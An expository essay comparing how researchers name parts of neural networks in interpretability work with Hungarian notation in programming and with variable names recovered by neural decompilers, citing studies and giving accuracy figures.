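# Naming the parts of neural networks: labels for purpose and labels for implementation

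## Units inside a neural network and what a name can say about them

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that studies the numbers inside a trained neural network, as well as its answers, to work out how it computes its outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the resulting computation, so most of its working parts have no names until researchers name them. The same part of a language model can have two kinds of name. A semantic label, such as "the Texas feature", describes what the part stands for or does, while a representational label, such as "a direction in layer 14", describes how the network stores or builds it. Programmers can likewise name variables for their purpose or their storage type, as the two versions of a convention called Hungarian notation do.

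### The parts that get names

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and the researchers wanted to know whether the model does too.

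A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then changes these lists through arithmetic. The numbers that the model computes for a particular input are its activations, so they differ between the Dallas sentence and a soup recipe. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine what each layer does. They are set by training and stay the same from one input to the next.

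Haiku is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. At every token position a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another only through it. In symbols, the stream after layer ℓ is

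h_ℓ = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ),

where h_0 is the token's initial list and a_k and m_k are what the two halves of layer k have added.

The a terms come from attention heads, which move information between positions. A head can take information from the stream at "Dallas" and add it to the stream at the final "is". The m terms come from multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on one position at a time. An MLP consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function to produce a single activation. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model outputs "Austin" because its logit is highest.

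Early researchers named individual neurons, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron might respond to Texas, to legal boilerplate and to the digit 7. So researchers turned to directions. A direction φ is a list of weights, one for each number in the activations h, and the weighted sum φ·h measures how strongly the direction is present. A single neuron is the special case in which every weight but one is zero. In the residual stream, researchers have another reason to look beyond single coordinates because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space together with the matrices that act on it would not change the model's behavior.

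A popular explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class this as a hypothesis for large models, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise when a model has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

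The usual tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small second network that takes the activations h at one place in the model and rewrites them as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. In the standard version, researchers train it to minimise

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where z lists how active each feature is and D turns that list back into activations. The first term penalises a poor copy and the other penalises having much active at once. What comes out is a numbered list of directions, none of them with a word attached. It is also an imperfect copy. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a test on GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features: when the rewritten activations replaced the real ones, the model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

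A circuit is a set of parts, plus the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the SAE with 30 million features, sorted the active ones into groups by meaning, and traced which groups drove which. "Dallas" features drove "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features drove features the researchers labelled "say Austin". There was also a more direct path to the answer, active in parallel. This prompt was one of their successes. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

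The word "feature" is ambiguous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers use it for: neurons, directions, entries in an SAE's dictionary, and nodes in a circuit. "Unit" is a safer word for any named part of a network, including attention heads and whole circuits.

### Ablation and steering

Watching activations shows when a unit is active. To learn what effect the unit has, researchers intervene on it and run the model to see what changes. Ablation removes the unit's contribution by setting it to zero or to a neutral reference value. Steering adds the unit's direction to the activations or amplifies it.

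Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger intervention than ablation, setting features to a negative multiple of their normal value. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then combined suppression with steering by turning down the "Texas" features and turning up the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had fixed their labels before running these tests, so they could not adjust the names to fit the results.

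Barez and colleagues separate three things such experiments can measure. Let M be a score for how well the model performs some behaviour.

- Necessity is 1 − M(unit ablated)/M(intact), so a unit whose removal halves the score gets 0.5.
- Sufficiency is the share of the score that survives when the researcher ablates everything except the unit.
- Specificity compares the unit's effect on the behaviour in question with its effect on other behaviours.

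A unit can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, ablating a unit that every sentence depends on will ruin the Dallas answer, along with everything else the network does.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that when researchers ablate attention heads, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. A small effect therefore does not show that a unit was idle. A large effect can also mislead, as in an example they take from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain stops the bird singing because it disrupts downstream circuits, but a bird with permanent damage to the same region recovers its song.

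### A program without its variable names

Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program, which means working out what the program does from its machine instructions alone. The network's parameters correspond to the program's binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, its activations to the program's memory, and its neurons or feature directions to the program's variables.

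A line such as y = x + 5 means little to someone who does not know what x and y are, and that depends on how the rest of the program uses them. A reverse engineer usually has no variable names to go on. Memory is also one long stretch of bits, so the engineer must decide where each variable begins and ends before working out what it means. Olah argued that interpretability researchers must likewise divide the activations into pieces that make sense separately, then assign meanings to the pieces. They also need those meanings to interpret the weights, because a weight describes how one activation affects another. Olah thought that finding and understanding a network's variables was arguably the central task of the field.

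The comparison is weakest at the dividing step. Most compiled programs come from source code with variables, so there is an original division to recover, but a network has no source code. SAEs provide one division, though Hu and colleagues stress that the same activations allow others. A name may therefore be wrong because the researcher misread the unit, or because the researcher chose a unit that does not match a division in the network's computation.

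A programmer who calls a variable price_in_cents is deciding how the rest of the code should treat it. Such a declared name can be clumsy or go out of date, but it records the intention of someone entitled to decide the variable's purpose. An observer attaches an inferred name afterwards, and it can be false from the start. Engineers declared the terms "layer" and "attention head", but nearly all other names for parts of neural networks, including "Texas feature", are inferred. Sharkey and colleagues would treat every inferred description as a hypothesis until someone has tested it, and they complain that researchers have too often presented hypotheses as conclusions. Lindsey and colleagues call their own labels "very rough interpretations".

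### Five names for one feature

A researcher might give any of the following five names to feature 20,518 of a hypothetical SAE trained on the residual stream after layer 14 of a language model.

| Kind of name | Name for the imagined feature |
|---|---|
| Address | Layer 14 residual stream, this SAE, feature 20,518 |
| Input description | Text about Texas: its cities, politicians and football teams |
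| Output description | Raises the logits of "Texas", "Texan" and "Austin" |
| Role in a circuit | Holds the state, between looking up the city and looking up the capital |
| Mechanism | A direction that MLPs in layers 9 to 13 add at the city's position and that two heads in layer 17 copy to the end of the sentence |

All five could be true together, but a researcher needs different evidence for each.

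An address needs only accurate record-keeping. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of AI models that use software tools, identifies a feature by the model, the source of the SAE and the index, and treats the verbal label as a brief anchor. An address can't misdescribe a feature because it doesn't describe it, but it applies only to one particular SAE. If the SAE is retrained from a different random start, number 20,518 will be a different direction, and the new SAE may have no close counterpart to the old one.

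To write the input description, a researcher collects the texts on which the feature is most active and looks for what they share. Software can do this easily for millions of features, but the result is only a correlation. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which people gave dramatically different meanings to the same direction depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. People can also find plausible explanations for arbitrarily chosen directions. A better test is to predict the feature's activity on new texts, including difficult cases such as a paragraph about the Alamo that never mentions Texas, or a recipe for Texas toast.

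The output description is a claim about the feature's effects, and strong activity on Texas text does not establish it. A quick check is to multiply the feature's direction by the model's final matrix and list the tokens whose logits rise. This measures only the direct effect, and a feature in layer 14 may affect the output mostly through later layers, so steering is the fuller test. Input and output descriptions can differ completely for the same unit. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a labelling prompt that separates features tied to particular input tokens, features that promote a next token (labelled "say X"), and abstract features in the middle that fit neither description.

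A role is harder to establish because the claim involves other units. The Sacramento result shows that the "Texas" group matters, but does not by itself establish that the group is an intermediate step. The same result could occur without any lookup if the "California" features merely made all Californian words likelier and another group made all capitals likelier, since the two effects together would favour "Sacramento". Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role, and they advise working out which intermediate quantities each rival account predicts will change. The suppression experiments partly do this, since they tracked the "say Austin" features as well as the final word.

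Understanding a mechanism requires studying the weights. Sharkey and colleagues observe that SAEs find directions in the activations, which the network's mechanisms act on, and that the mechanisms themselves need separate work. The Dallas study's method copies the attention patterns from the original model and holds them fixed, so it cannot explain why a head moves information from one position rather than another. The most convincing way to check an explanation of a mechanism is to build the mechanism by hand. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case in which researchers replaced parts of a curve detector in an image-recognition network with simple handmade substitutes.

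Classifying a label as "semantic or representational" is therefore too coarse. The input description, the output description and the role are all semantic, but showing one does not show the others. Two researchers who label the same unit "Texas" and "say Austin" may not disagree. The mechanism is representational, but so is the far weaker statement that the unit is a direction and not a neuron. The address is neither semantic nor representational. There are finer scales, such as the six levels of claim about a feature in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

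The neuroscientist David Marr proposed an older scheme in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his 1982 book *Vision*. He argued that an information-processing device must be understood at three levels, which he explained using a cash register. The top level is the problem the device solves. The register adds because addition fits our expectations about shopping, such as that the order of the goods should not change the bill. The middle level is the representation and the algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and the rule for carrying digits. The bottom level is the physical realisation, in gears or transistors. Marr therefore puts representation on the same level as the algorithm, whereas a "representational label" may describe either an encoding or the hardware beneath it. A role in a circuit, which counts here as semantic, belongs mostly to Marr's middle level. Researchers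 also disagree about where the parts of a network belong in Marr's scheme. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, place the study of circuits and the use of SAEs at the bottom level, although a circuit diagram like the Dallas one reads much more like an algorithm. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) attributes the difficulty to missing names, because before anyone has interpreted a trained network, all we can say at the middle level is that its vectors are the representation and running it is the algorithm.

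## Hungarian notation: names for purpose and names for storage type

A programmer knows what a new variable is for but still has to decide what its name should record. In the early days of DOS, Charles Simonyi of Microsoft introduced a convention in which each name begins with a short code for the variable's type. Programmers called it Hungarian notation, after Simonyi's native country and because the names looked foreign. It later split into two versions. In Apps Hungarian, which Microsoft's applications division used for Word and Excel, the prefix shows which operations make sense for a variable. In Systems Hungarian, which spread with Windows, the prefix repeats the variable's storage type. Simonyi's paper does not separate purpose from storage type as cleanly as most retellings do, in which he asked for names that record purpose and his readers thought he meant storage type.

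### What Simonyi meant by a type

In *Hungarian Notation* (1999, a Microsoft reprint of the original paper), Simonyi proposed naming all quantities by their types. He defined a quantity's type by the set of operations that a program can apply to it, so two quantities have the same type when the same operations are meaningful for both.

"Operation" here includes not only arithmetic but also use as the subscript of a particular array or as the second argument of a particular procedure. Simonyi's example is a procedure Position(x, y), which takes two coordinates. If both are integers, a C compiler accepts Position(y, x) as well as Position(x, y), but the swapped call is nonsense, so x and y have different types in Simonyi's sense.

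Storage matters under this definition too. Simonyi called his definition of type a superset of the usual one, which considers only a quantity's representation. He reasoned that if two quantities have different representations, some operation will apply to one and not to the other. For example, his tag st marks a string whose first byte holds its length, while sz marks a string that ends with a zero. A program can read the length of an st directly but has to scan an sz until it reaches the zero. The two need different code, although someone interested only in purpose might give them the same name.

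His list of common tags also includes w, for a word of memory with arbitrary contents, and b, for a byte that need not hold a character. These are representational labels, and he used w in his sample routine, which has an array of words called rgwDic and a hash code called wHash. The paper therefore gave readers some basis for thinking that prefixes describe storage. Klunder (2001), in *The Hungarian Naming Convention*, a guide to Apps Hungarian, was stricter and called b incorrect for most purposes, because a tag should describe what a variable is for, not its size.

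The superset claim is hard to reconcile with some of the tags in use. Klunder's f covers both a flag stored in one bit and a flag stored in a whole word, which would need different tags if every difference in representation made a difference in type. Simonyi himself recommended a new tag for each data structure, instead of one assembled from its fields, because in his experience the fields often changed while the operations on the structure stayed the same.

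He did not think the boundary had to be exact, because the names were for human readers. If a programmer classified a quantity wrongly, he wrote, "we have a style problem, not a bug". The program runs the same whatever its variables are called, but inferring the wrong name for a network feature is a factual error about the network.

### Building a name and checking it

A name in Simonyi's scheme is a tag followed, where necessary, by a qualifier. In rowFirst, row is the tag and First distinguishes this row from others. Some qualifiers have fixed meanings. For example, a loop over an interval of rows should include rowLast, the last row, but stop before rowLim, the upper limit. A few constructors build new types out of old ones.

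| Constructor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Pointer to | px, the memory address of an x |
| c | Count of | cch, a number of characters |
| d | Difference between two | dx, the distance from one x to another |
| rg | Array of | rgch, an array of characters, with positions ich |
| mp | Array that maps one type to another | mpcopx, which takes a co and gives a pointer to an x |

Simonyi's best example is a line from an imagined graphics program in which co is the tag for a colour:

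`if co == coRed then *mpcopx[coRed] += dx`

The comparison sets one co against another. The array mpcopx expects a co as its subscript and gets coRed, so it returns a px. The asterisk fetches whatever the pointer points to, which removes the p and leaves an x. Adding a dx to an x gives another x. In short:

mpcopx[co] → px, *px → x, x + dx → x.

Simonyi compared this to physicists' dimension checks, which rule out adding a length to a time. A programmer can do the check from the letters alone, without knowing what x measures. It would show that mpcopx[dx] is a mistake even if the program stored colours and distances as the same integer type, in which case the compiler would not report an error.

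Simonyi thought the check eliminated the most common kinds of bug, though he gave no figures. His sample routine contains a misleading name that passes the check. The name cwSz should mean the number of words of memory in a string, but the variable holds the number of words in the string minus two bytes, because the surrounding data structure already includes those two bytes. Simonyi noticed this and said it deserved a comment or an extra qualifier.

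He also advised against choosing a common English word as the tag, which is what most people would do first. A graphics program may have hardware codes for colours as well as positions in a colour table, so "color" would fit several types. Programmers discussing the code would also have trouble telling the ordinary word from the technical one. He preferred an arbitrary abbreviation such as co, with ample comments where it first appears, and kept English for the qualifiers, as in coRed. Because co means little by itself, it is a semantic label only for people who have the glossary. Klunder points out that it could just as easily stand for a geometric coordinate or a commanding officer.

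Klunder's advice on qualifiers addresses a problem similar to naming network features. Suppose a program sets a flag when part of a window has just come into view. Klunder would call it fDirty. The name fUncovered describes only one of the events that can put the window in this state, and fNeedsUpdate describes what should happen next but omits that the current contents are unusable. fUncovered and fNeedsUpdate correspond roughly to an input description and an output description, and Klunder wanted a name for the state in between.

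Simonyi judged names by a thought experiment in which two programmers who cannot communicate win a large reward if they write identical text for the same program. Without agreed tags, they would rarely win. *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) found that developers varied widely in the names they gave to variables and functions. *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017), by Avidan and Feitelson, cites an older study in which two people favoured the same term for an object less than a fifth of the time.

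### Window coordinates and unsafe strings

Word needed names of this kind because it uses two coordinate systems. Schaut (2004), who worked on the program, explains in a post also titled *Hungarian Notation* that Word lays out text in coordinates based on the font's design units, which do not depend on the screen. It then converts these to window coordinates to draw the text. In Apps Hungarian, xl is a horizontal position in the layout and xw is one in the window. A letter might have xl = 5000 and xw = 310, and if the user scrolls sideways, only xw changes.

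Both are integers, so the compiler accepts xw = xl, and the letter appears in the wrong place. The correct line is xw = XwFromXl(xl). The function's name starts with the type it returns, so Xw is next to xw and Xl is next to xl, which makes a mismatch easy to see.

The best-known defence of Apps Hungarian is Joel Spolsky's essay *Making Wrong Code Look Wrong* (2005), whose main example concerns web security. If a site asks for a visitor's name and then prints it back unchanged, the visitor can type in a script, which will run as if the site had written it. To prevent this, the site must encode the text before printing it, replacing characters such as quotation marks and angle brackets with harmless codes.

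When to encode the text is less obvious. If the program encodes everything on arrival, it will store encoded text that other systems, such as a credit card processor, cannot use. If it encodes everything on the way out, it will ruin the site's own HTML, such as line-break tags. So the program has to hold both encoded and unencoded text, and the compiler treats both as strings.

Spolsky's solution was to start the name of every string that came from a user with us, for "unsafe string", and the name of every string that is encoded or comes from a trusted source with s. Anyone can then judge each line separately:

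| Line | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| us = Request("name") | Right | Request returns what the visitor typed, so the result is unsafe |
| s = Request("name") | Wrong | Unsafe text goes into a variable reserved for safe text |
| usName = us | Right | Unsafe text stays marked as unsafe |
| sName = us | Wrong | The text changes its mark without any encoding |
| sName = Encode(us) | Right | Encoding makes the text safe |
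| Write usName | Wrong | The page would print unsafe text |
| Write sName | Right | The text is safe to print |

He then extended the rule to functions. Request becomes UsRequest, Encode becomes SFromUs and Write becomes WriteS, so that a correct line such as sName = SFromUs(usName) has matching letters wherever two names meet. A reviewer no longer has to trace a string back through pages of code to where it entered the program. But the method relies on someone looking at every line, as Spolsky admits. If a reviewer misses sName = us once, every later use of sName will look correct.

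The us prefix is a purely semantic label. It records where the text came from and what the program may do with it. A programmer can't determine either by inspecting the stored value, because the encoded and unencoded strings can be identical, as they are for a visitor called Elmer.

### How the prefix came to mean storage

In Systems Hungarian, l marks a long integer and ul an unsigned long. The prefix dw marks a double word, which Spolsky notes is also an unsigned long. In *Hugarian notation* (2004), Osterman, who had worked with both conventions at Microsoft, compares the Systems name dwNumberOfBytes with the Apps name cb for a parameter that holds a number of bytes. The Systems name includes the purpose, but in free text, which varies between programmers. Osterman found that a count of characters might be called iMaxLength in one Windows function and cchWideChar in another, whereas Apps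 Hungarian has only cch.

Nobody has a firm account of how the change happened. Spolsky writes that documentation writers on the Windows team appear to have invented the new version inadvertently, after someone took "type" in the compiler's sense. A commenter on Schaut's post says instead that the Windows user interface team, led by Scott Ludwig, adopted the convention for Windows 3.1. Osterman also named Ludwig, then added a correction that refers readers to Ludwig's own account. Schaut blames Simonyi's choice of the word "type" but admits to knowing little about what followed. None of them mentions that Simonyi's list already contained w and b, which would have made the narrower reading easier.

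Sources agree more about how Systems Hungarian spread. Many people learned to program for Windows from Charles Petzold's book *Programming Windows*, which explained the prefix as the variable's data type, so that the i in iCmdShow stands for "integer". In Apps Hungarian, i already meant an index into an array, so the letter now had two meanings. In *The Demise of Hungarian Notation*, Petzold (2006) denies inventing the storage style but accepts that books like his spread it. With the first release of .NET, Microsoft began advising programmers not to use Hungarian notation at all.

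### Objections and replies

Critics usually begin by calling the prefix redundant, because the declaration already gives a variable's storage type and the compiler already checks it. Lippert (2003), in *What's up with Hungarian Notation?*, agrees, but only about Systems Hungarian. From `iFoo = iBar + iBlah` he learns only that some integers are involved, but from `cbFoo = cchBar + cbBlah` he can tell that someone has added a number of characters to a number of bytes, which will fail wherever a character can take up more than one byte.

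In 1996 Lippert went through the string library of VBScript, a Microsoft scripting language, and gave every variable its proper Apps prefix. He reports that he found a considerable number of bugs just by doing this. The case is unusual because the code already more or less worked when he added the names. Unlike someone recovering names from a compiled binary, he had the source, but he still had to work out what each variable held. Presumably he found the bugs where no single prefix fit.

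Petzold offers a limited defence of storage prefixes. The C family of languages has intricate rules for arithmetic that mixes numeric types, such as an unsigned short and a signed long, so seeing the types in the names can help. He stopped using the prefixes once his programs used only two numeric types, which were easy to tell apart. He kept names such as btnCancel for a button, though he wasn't sure whether that counted as Hungarian. By Simonyi's test btn is a good tag, since clicking makes sense for a button, and in this case the storage type coincides with the purpose.

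Names that record storage type can also become inaccurate when the type changes. Chen (2003), in *What do the letters W and L stand for*, gives the classic example of WPARAM and LPARAM, two values carried by Windows messages. In 16-bit Windows, the first was a 16-bit word and the second a 32-bit long, hence the letters. Both became 32 bits long in 32-bit Windows and 64 in 64-bit Windows, but the names stayed. Lippert argues that a purpose prefix survives such changes because a count remains a count however many bits it occupies. If the purpose changes, the programmer has to revisit every use of the variable anyway.

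People who want names to describe purpose may still disagree about what the purpose is. Osterman describes heated debates at Microsoft over what to call a pointer that is declared as pointing to a single foo but that the routine receiving it treats as the start of an array. The name could be pfoo, after the declared type, or rgfoo, after how the routine uses it. The original guide left this open, and a later edition recommended naming by intent.

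Smalltalk has no type declarations, so its programmers often name a procedure's arguments after the kind of object they expect, such as aString. In *A Case Study on Type Hints in Method Argument Names*, Spasojević, Lungu and Nierstrasz (2016) measured how often these hints are right. They examined 146,297 arguments from 114 projects and could extract a type from about half of the names. They then ran the example programs of two projects and compared the hints with the objects actually passed. Overall, 76% of the hints were correct, with 89% in one project and 65% in the other.

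Some of the failures would not have troubled Simonyi, because the names were wrong about representation but right about the operations. Two arguments called aFloat received integers, but the code used them only for arithmetic, where integers work just as well. In 13 other cases the name indicated a block of code but the argument was the name of a procedure, which Smalltalk can run in the same way. Other names, such as aShape for an object from an unrelated family of shapes, would mislead a newcomer whether taken to describe representation or operations.

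The most serious objection to Apps Hungarian is that the compiler should catch the mistakes that the prefixes are meant to reveal. In a reply to Spolsky, the Microsoft blogger Gregg (2005) proposed making UserString and ResponseString separate classes, so that a program that confused them would not compile. He argued that compilers are better than people at finding such mistakes. Colleagues could also read the class names without learning a set of prefixes, and a security reviewer could check one file instead of the whole program.

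Lippert had already conceded that Apps Hungarian makes up for a deficiency in the type system, but he observed that hardly anyone defined a phone-number type even in languages where it was easy to do so. One of Gregg's commenters added that many languages do not let programmers extend the built-in string, and that programmers would have to write their own version of Write that accepts only safe text. Schaut suggests declaring X and Y as separate names for the integer type, but C treats such names as synonyms, so its compiler would still accept Position(y, x).

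Where a language allows separate types with little overhead, Gregg's argument is convincing, because a check that always runs is better than one that depends on a reviewer's attention.

Programmers still need informative names when they use a type checker. Flint, Dyer and Sharif (2026), in *Do Developers Read Type Information?*, cite a study in which researchers added type annotations to JavaScript code with 400 known bugs, and two type checkers caught only 60 of them. Flint and colleagues also tracked the eyes of 22 programmers, mostly undergraduates, as they summarised TypeScript code or looked for bugs in it. The participants did not look at lines with declarations more often when those lines included type annotations. The programs were short and many participants had little experience of TypeScript, but the result does not support the idea that readers want to see storage types.

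### What names do to readers

In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* (2017), Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt asked 72 professional C# developers to find defects in code whose names were single letters, abbreviations or whole words, and concluded that words help comprehension. This counts somewhat against Simonyi's short tags, although he meant them for a team that had learned them, and the developers in the experiment were new to the code.

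The benefit of descriptive names depends on the task. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Code Comprehension* (2018), 88 Java developers found semantic errors about 14% faster with descriptive names than with shorter, less descriptive ones. The advantage disappeared when they looked for syntax errors, which they could find without understanding the program. The advantage for semantic errors was clear only among the more experienced developers.

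Misleading names are a separate problem, which Avidan and Feitelson came across by accident. They gave nine professional developers six procedures from popular Java libraries and asked what each one did. One group saw the original variable names. The other began with the letters a, b, c and so on in their place. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had recommended this kind of substitution for testing how much a program's names contribute. Neither group saw the names of the procedures.

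The original names helped a great deal for three procedures. Developers who had them took 2.5 to 8 minutes to understand a procedure that reverses part of an array, while those who started with letters took 7 to 19 minutes. For another procedure, the times were 2 to 7 minutes for developers who had the names and 12.5 to 22 minutes for those who started with letters.

Two of the other procedures gave the opposite result. One replaces individual characters in a string, using parameters named searchChars and replaceChars. Two of the four developers who saw these names from the start wrongly concluded that it replaces one whole string with another, while everyone who started with letters got it right. The other procedure shortens a string by cutting out its middle, and it contains an integer whose name, apart from a typing error, is targetString. With the original names, one developer gave up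 after 21 minutes and another gave a wrong answer. Everyone who started with letters succeeded.

*Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) says the result showed that these names were worse than meaningless letters. This slightly overstates the result, because the group that began with letters later saw the original names in two stages. For the character-replacing procedure, the names they saw in the first stage were always enough for them to reach the answer. So the same names could help people who had already studied the code and mislead people who read them first. Avidan and Feitelson noticed that developers found it hard to give up an idea of what a procedure did once they had formed it. The groups were tiny, but the researchers had not chosen the procedures for their bad names, and the people who wrote the libraries presumably thought the names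 were fine.

A wrong type name can do similar harm. Spiza and Hanenberg (2014) had 20 developers work with an unfamiliar library in which type names appeared in the code but no compiler checked them. The names alone made the developers faster, but a single wrong one made them measurably slower than developers who had no type names.

A larger study found a much smaller effect. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reports an earlier experiment in which 50 computer science students predicted the output of short functions. They were right 40.5% of the time with the original names, 38.7% with meaningless names and 38.0% with misleading ones. Beginners' accuracy fell from 34.2% with the original names to 26.3% with misleading ones, while that of the most experienced students rose from 40.5% to 55.6%. That rise may be noise, since dividing 50 students by experience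 and by version of the code leaves few answers in each group. The task also differs from Avidan and Feitelson's. A student can predict an output by following the code step by step, without working out what the function is for.

Le and colleagues gave the same functions to seven small language models. Meaningless names barely changed the scores of the two most accurate models, but misleading names lowered them. One model scored 63.8% with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless names and 51.8% with misleading names. The other scored 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%, respectively.

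Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, tested larger models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, which are now far behind the best. They replaced the variable names in one piece of code with names from an unrelated piece, which left the code's behaviour unchanged. The models' summaries then tended to describe what the borrowed names suggested instead of what the code did. Changes to the prompt and further training did not remove the effect. It was smaller when the researchers asked for a variable's type and the surrounding code determined it.

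## Decompiled programs: names recovered without the programmer

A decompiler turns a compiled program into C-like code that does roughly the same thing. Security analysts use decompilers to study malware and to look for bugs in software whose source code they don't have. The compiled program usually lacks the variable names its programmer chose, so the analyst has to infer new ones, much as an interpretability researcher does for a network's features. Unlike the features, the variables had original names, and anyone with the source code can compare those with the analyst's.

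### What compilation discards

A processor works with registers, memory addresses and jumps, so a compiler can discard anything that only people need. *DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin and colleagues, 2019) lists comments, variable names, user-defined types and idiomatic structure among the losses. In its example, a `for` loop and a `while` loop that both add up the numbers from 0 to 9 compile to identical instructions, so no decompiler can tell which one the programmer wrote. *Decaf* (2026) calls this the one-to-many nature of decompilation.

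Compilation can also erase the boundaries between variables. Chen, Lacomis and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types*, describe an array of three characters followed by an integer. The compiler inserts an unused byte between them for alignment, and the decompiler can't determine whether that byte is padding or a fourth character. In another example, the decompiler turns a structure holding a point's x and y coordinates into a plain array of two numbers. Decompilers also produce variables that weren't in the source code, for instance when the compiled code makes a temporary copy of a value.

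### Default names and an analyst's names

IDA, a widely used reverse-engineering tool, makes up a name for anything that lacks one. As its maker explains in Hex-Rays' *Igor's tip of the week 34*, the name consists of a prefix for the kind of item and a suffix that usually comes from its address. The prefix `sub_` marks the start of a function, `dword_` marks 32 bits of data, and `off_` marks data that contains a pointer. In decompiled code, arguments typically become `a1` and `a2`, and local variables become `v1` and `v2`. An invented function might look like this:

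```
int sub_401000(int a1, int a2)
{
    int v1;
    v1 = a1 * a2;
    if (v1 > dword_40A010)
        v1 = dword_40A010;
    return v1;
}
```

The function multiplies two numbers and caps the result at a value stored elsewhere. Its default names are addresses or serial numbers, and the prefix `dword_` adds a storage type, as prefixes do in Systems Hungarian. All are accurate, but none indicates what the function is for.

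Suppose the analyst finds that the code calling this function reads due dates from a library's loan records and prints the result after the words "Amount owed". The analyst might then rename everything:

```
int late_fee(int days_late, int daily_rate)
{
    int fee;
    fee = days_late * daily_rate;
    if (fee > max_fee)
        fee = max_fee;
    return fee;
}
```

The evidence for these names came from outside the function. The same code could just as well compute a shipping charge from a weight and a price per kilogram. O'Reilly's *Enhancing Disassembly*, an excerpt from a malware-analysis handbook, recommends this kind of renaming, such as changing `sub_401000` to `ReverseBackdoorThread`, partly so that an analyst has to work out each function only once.

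Decompilers guess a few names by rule. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) describes systems that name the two arguments of `strcpy`, a standard function for copying strings, after their roles as source and destination. Such rules work only for patterns that someone anticipated. In an example from *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023), IDA named a variable `n`, which suggests a length. The programmer had named it `ip_hdrlen`, for the length of an internet packet's header.

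### Learning names from other people's code

Programmers tend to use the same names in similar contexts, and DIRE, the system Lacomis and colleagues built, relies on this. To make training data, they collected C programs from GitHub and compiled them with debugging information, which preserves the original names. They decompiled each program once with this information and once without it, then matched the variables in the two versions by the addresses of the instructions that access them. This gave them about 3.2 million functions in which the correct name for every placeholder was known. DIRE takes a decompiled function as input, both as text and as a tree showing its structure, and outputs a name for each placeholder.

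DIRTY, the system of Chen and colleagues, predicts types as well. It chooses among 48,888 types found in open-source code, and computes their scores for a given variable as

s = Wz + W_m m + b,

where z summarises how the code uses the variable, m encodes where the variable is stored, how large it is and how it is divided internally, and W, W_m and b are learned. The second term lowers the scores of types that don't fit the memory. It doesn't exclude them outright, because the decompiler may have misjudged the layout, as with the padding byte. DIRTY predicts the type first and then uses it in predicting the name, so evidence about storage contributes to a guess about purpose.

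Pal, Bajaj and colleagues (2024) introduced a system called VarBERT in *Len or index or count, anything but v1*. Because ordinary source code is much easier to collect than decompiled code, they first trained VarBERT to fill in hidden variable names in 5.2 million source functions, then trained it further on decompiler output. VarBERT picks from a fixed vocabulary of frequent names, whereas DIRE and DIRTY assemble names from pieces, which sometimes produced results such as `fire_fire_fire_fire_fire_fire`. VarBERT also predicts whether a variable existed in the source, and is right roughly 80% to 90% of the time.

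Later systems differ in how much code they use as input and how much they generate. *STRIDE* (2024) relies mainly on the code immediately next to each mention of a variable. *Decaf* uses a language model, trained to favour code that compiles, to write the whole source function. Compiling is a useful test of the code but not of the names, since a compiler accepts either `late_fee` or `shipping_charge`.

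### How often the predictions are right

The usual score is the percentage of predictions that match the original source exactly.

| System | Test functions | Names | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRE | All | 74.3% | Not predicted |
| DIRE | Not in the training data | 35.3% | Not predicted |
| DIRTY | All | 66.4% | 75.8% |
| DIRTY | Not in the training data | 36.9% | 56.4% |
| VarBERT | Not in the training data | 54.4% | Not predicted |
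| VarBERT | From programs not in the training data | 42.4% | Not predicted |

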